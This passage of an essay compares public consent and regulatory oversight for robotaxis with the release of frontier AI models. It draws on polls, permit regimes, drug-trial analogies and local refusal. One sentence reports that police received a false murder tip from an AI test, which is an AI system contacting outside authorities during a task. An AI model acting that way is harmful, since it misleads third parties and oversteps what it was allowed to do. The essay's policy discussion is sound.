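Robotaxi passengers accept some risk by getting in, but nearby pedestrians have no such choice. In YouGov's poll, 62% of people said they would feel unsafe as pedestrians in a city with driverless cars, compared with 26% in a city without them. However, *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a 2018 study in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated vehicles more favourably than drivers did, perhaps because human drivers worry them most.

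Pedestrians don't consent to each human driver either. Governments license drivers on everyone's behalf, and they can do the same for automated vehicles. The objection is stronger for test vehicles, because nobody yet knows whether *s* is below *h*, and testing on public streets makes the people there subjects of an experiment they may not have agreed to join, as happened to the woman whom Uber's test car killed in Tempe.

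People who don't use AI, like pedestrians near automated vehicles, can be harmed by a technology they never agreed to. The Philadelphia police received a false murder tip from one of Anthropic's tests, which they had not agreed to take part in. Someone who has never used a chatbot can still lose money to a fraudster who uses one, or die in an attack planned with AI. Pedestrians can avoid the streets where robotaxis drive, at some inconvenience, but declining to use AI would not protect anyone from a pandemic that someone else used AI to start.

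Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, surveyed 8,567 US adults in early 2026, and three in four thought that communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport. People who had ridden in an automated vehicle trusted the technology more but wanted community oversight as much as everyone else did, so fear of the unfamiliar doesn't fully explain the wish for a say.

### Who can refuse

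Officials outside the company can often refuse to allow automated cars. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and ordered Waymo off its freeways, and in Britain an automated vehicle needs government authorisation. Texas is more permissive. A 2025 law requires companies to get the state's authorisation but lets them certify for themselves that they meet the requirements, according to FOX 4's *Poll*. Cities can have less power than states. State agencies issue California's permits, so after the blackout San Francisco's supervisors asked Waymo to cooperate on emergency plans.

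Even when a government makes the decision, few members of the public take part. When Britain asked for evidence on how safe automated vehicles should be, it received 80 responses, including 15 from individuals and none from disability groups, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles*. The workshops were partly meant to correct this.

The developer of a frontier model mostly decides whether to release it. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act require developers to report serious incidents, but neither requires a permit before each release. At OpenAI, the people who can veto a training run all work for the company. The British public rejects a similar arrangement for cars. TransportXtra reports that only 30% trust manufacturers to assess their own vehicles' safety, and that over half want an independent regulator or government body to oversee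 it. People might trust AI developers more, but it is hard to see why.

### The comparison with drug trials

In December 2025, the security expert Schneier presented two opposing arguments in *AI vs. Human Drivers*. A neurosurgeon writing in the New York Times had called driverless cars a "public health breakthrough" and compared the case for expanding them to ending a medical trial early because the treatment works so well that it would be wrong to keep giving patients a placebo. A co-writer of the forthcoming book *Driving Intelligence* argued that regulators would have halted a new drug's trial if it had led to so many deaths, and that the company couldn't defend itself by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway.

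Several of Schneier's readers replied that trials do make this comparison. People die in cancer trials, they argued, and the relevant test is whether more die with the drug than in the control group. The readers are right about the statistics, and their argument is the same as the one for comparing *s* with *h*.

But a drug company also needs permission to start a trial, and the patients have to agree to take part. The readers' reply includes neither requirement for pedestrians. The surgeon's comparison has a similar gap, since patients can still decline a drug after its trial ends early, while pedestrians can't opt out of sharing the street with robotaxis. For a general-purpose model, the comparison already fails at the trial stage, because most of the model's uses have no control group that could show when to stop.

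Advocates of early release can answer that delay also puts people at risk without their consent. If regulators hold back a safer car for a year, human drivers will kill some people whom the car would have saved. Waiting is therefore not neutral, and the lack of consent can't by itself decide between release and delay.

One could ask instead what people would agree to if they didn't know whether they would be among those harmed or those saved. A pedestrian would have good reason to accept a car that had clearly lowered the risk to pedestrians, but less reason to accept a test car of unknown safety or one that protected its passengers at pedestrians' expense. Koopman and Widen raise this concern about who bears the risk. With frontier AI, someone who is old or ill might accept a risk of catastrophe for a chance of a cure, while a healthy young person might refuse, and neither can consent for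 people who aren't born yet.

Surveys of what people would accept in theory also don't give a company permission to decide for them. Half of Americans say they don't want driverless taxis in their town, and an elected government could keep the taxis out of some towns while allowing them in others. The towns that refused would give up some safety, and everyone could compare the results. A town can't refuse a frontier model like this, because a model released anywhere can affect people everywhere.
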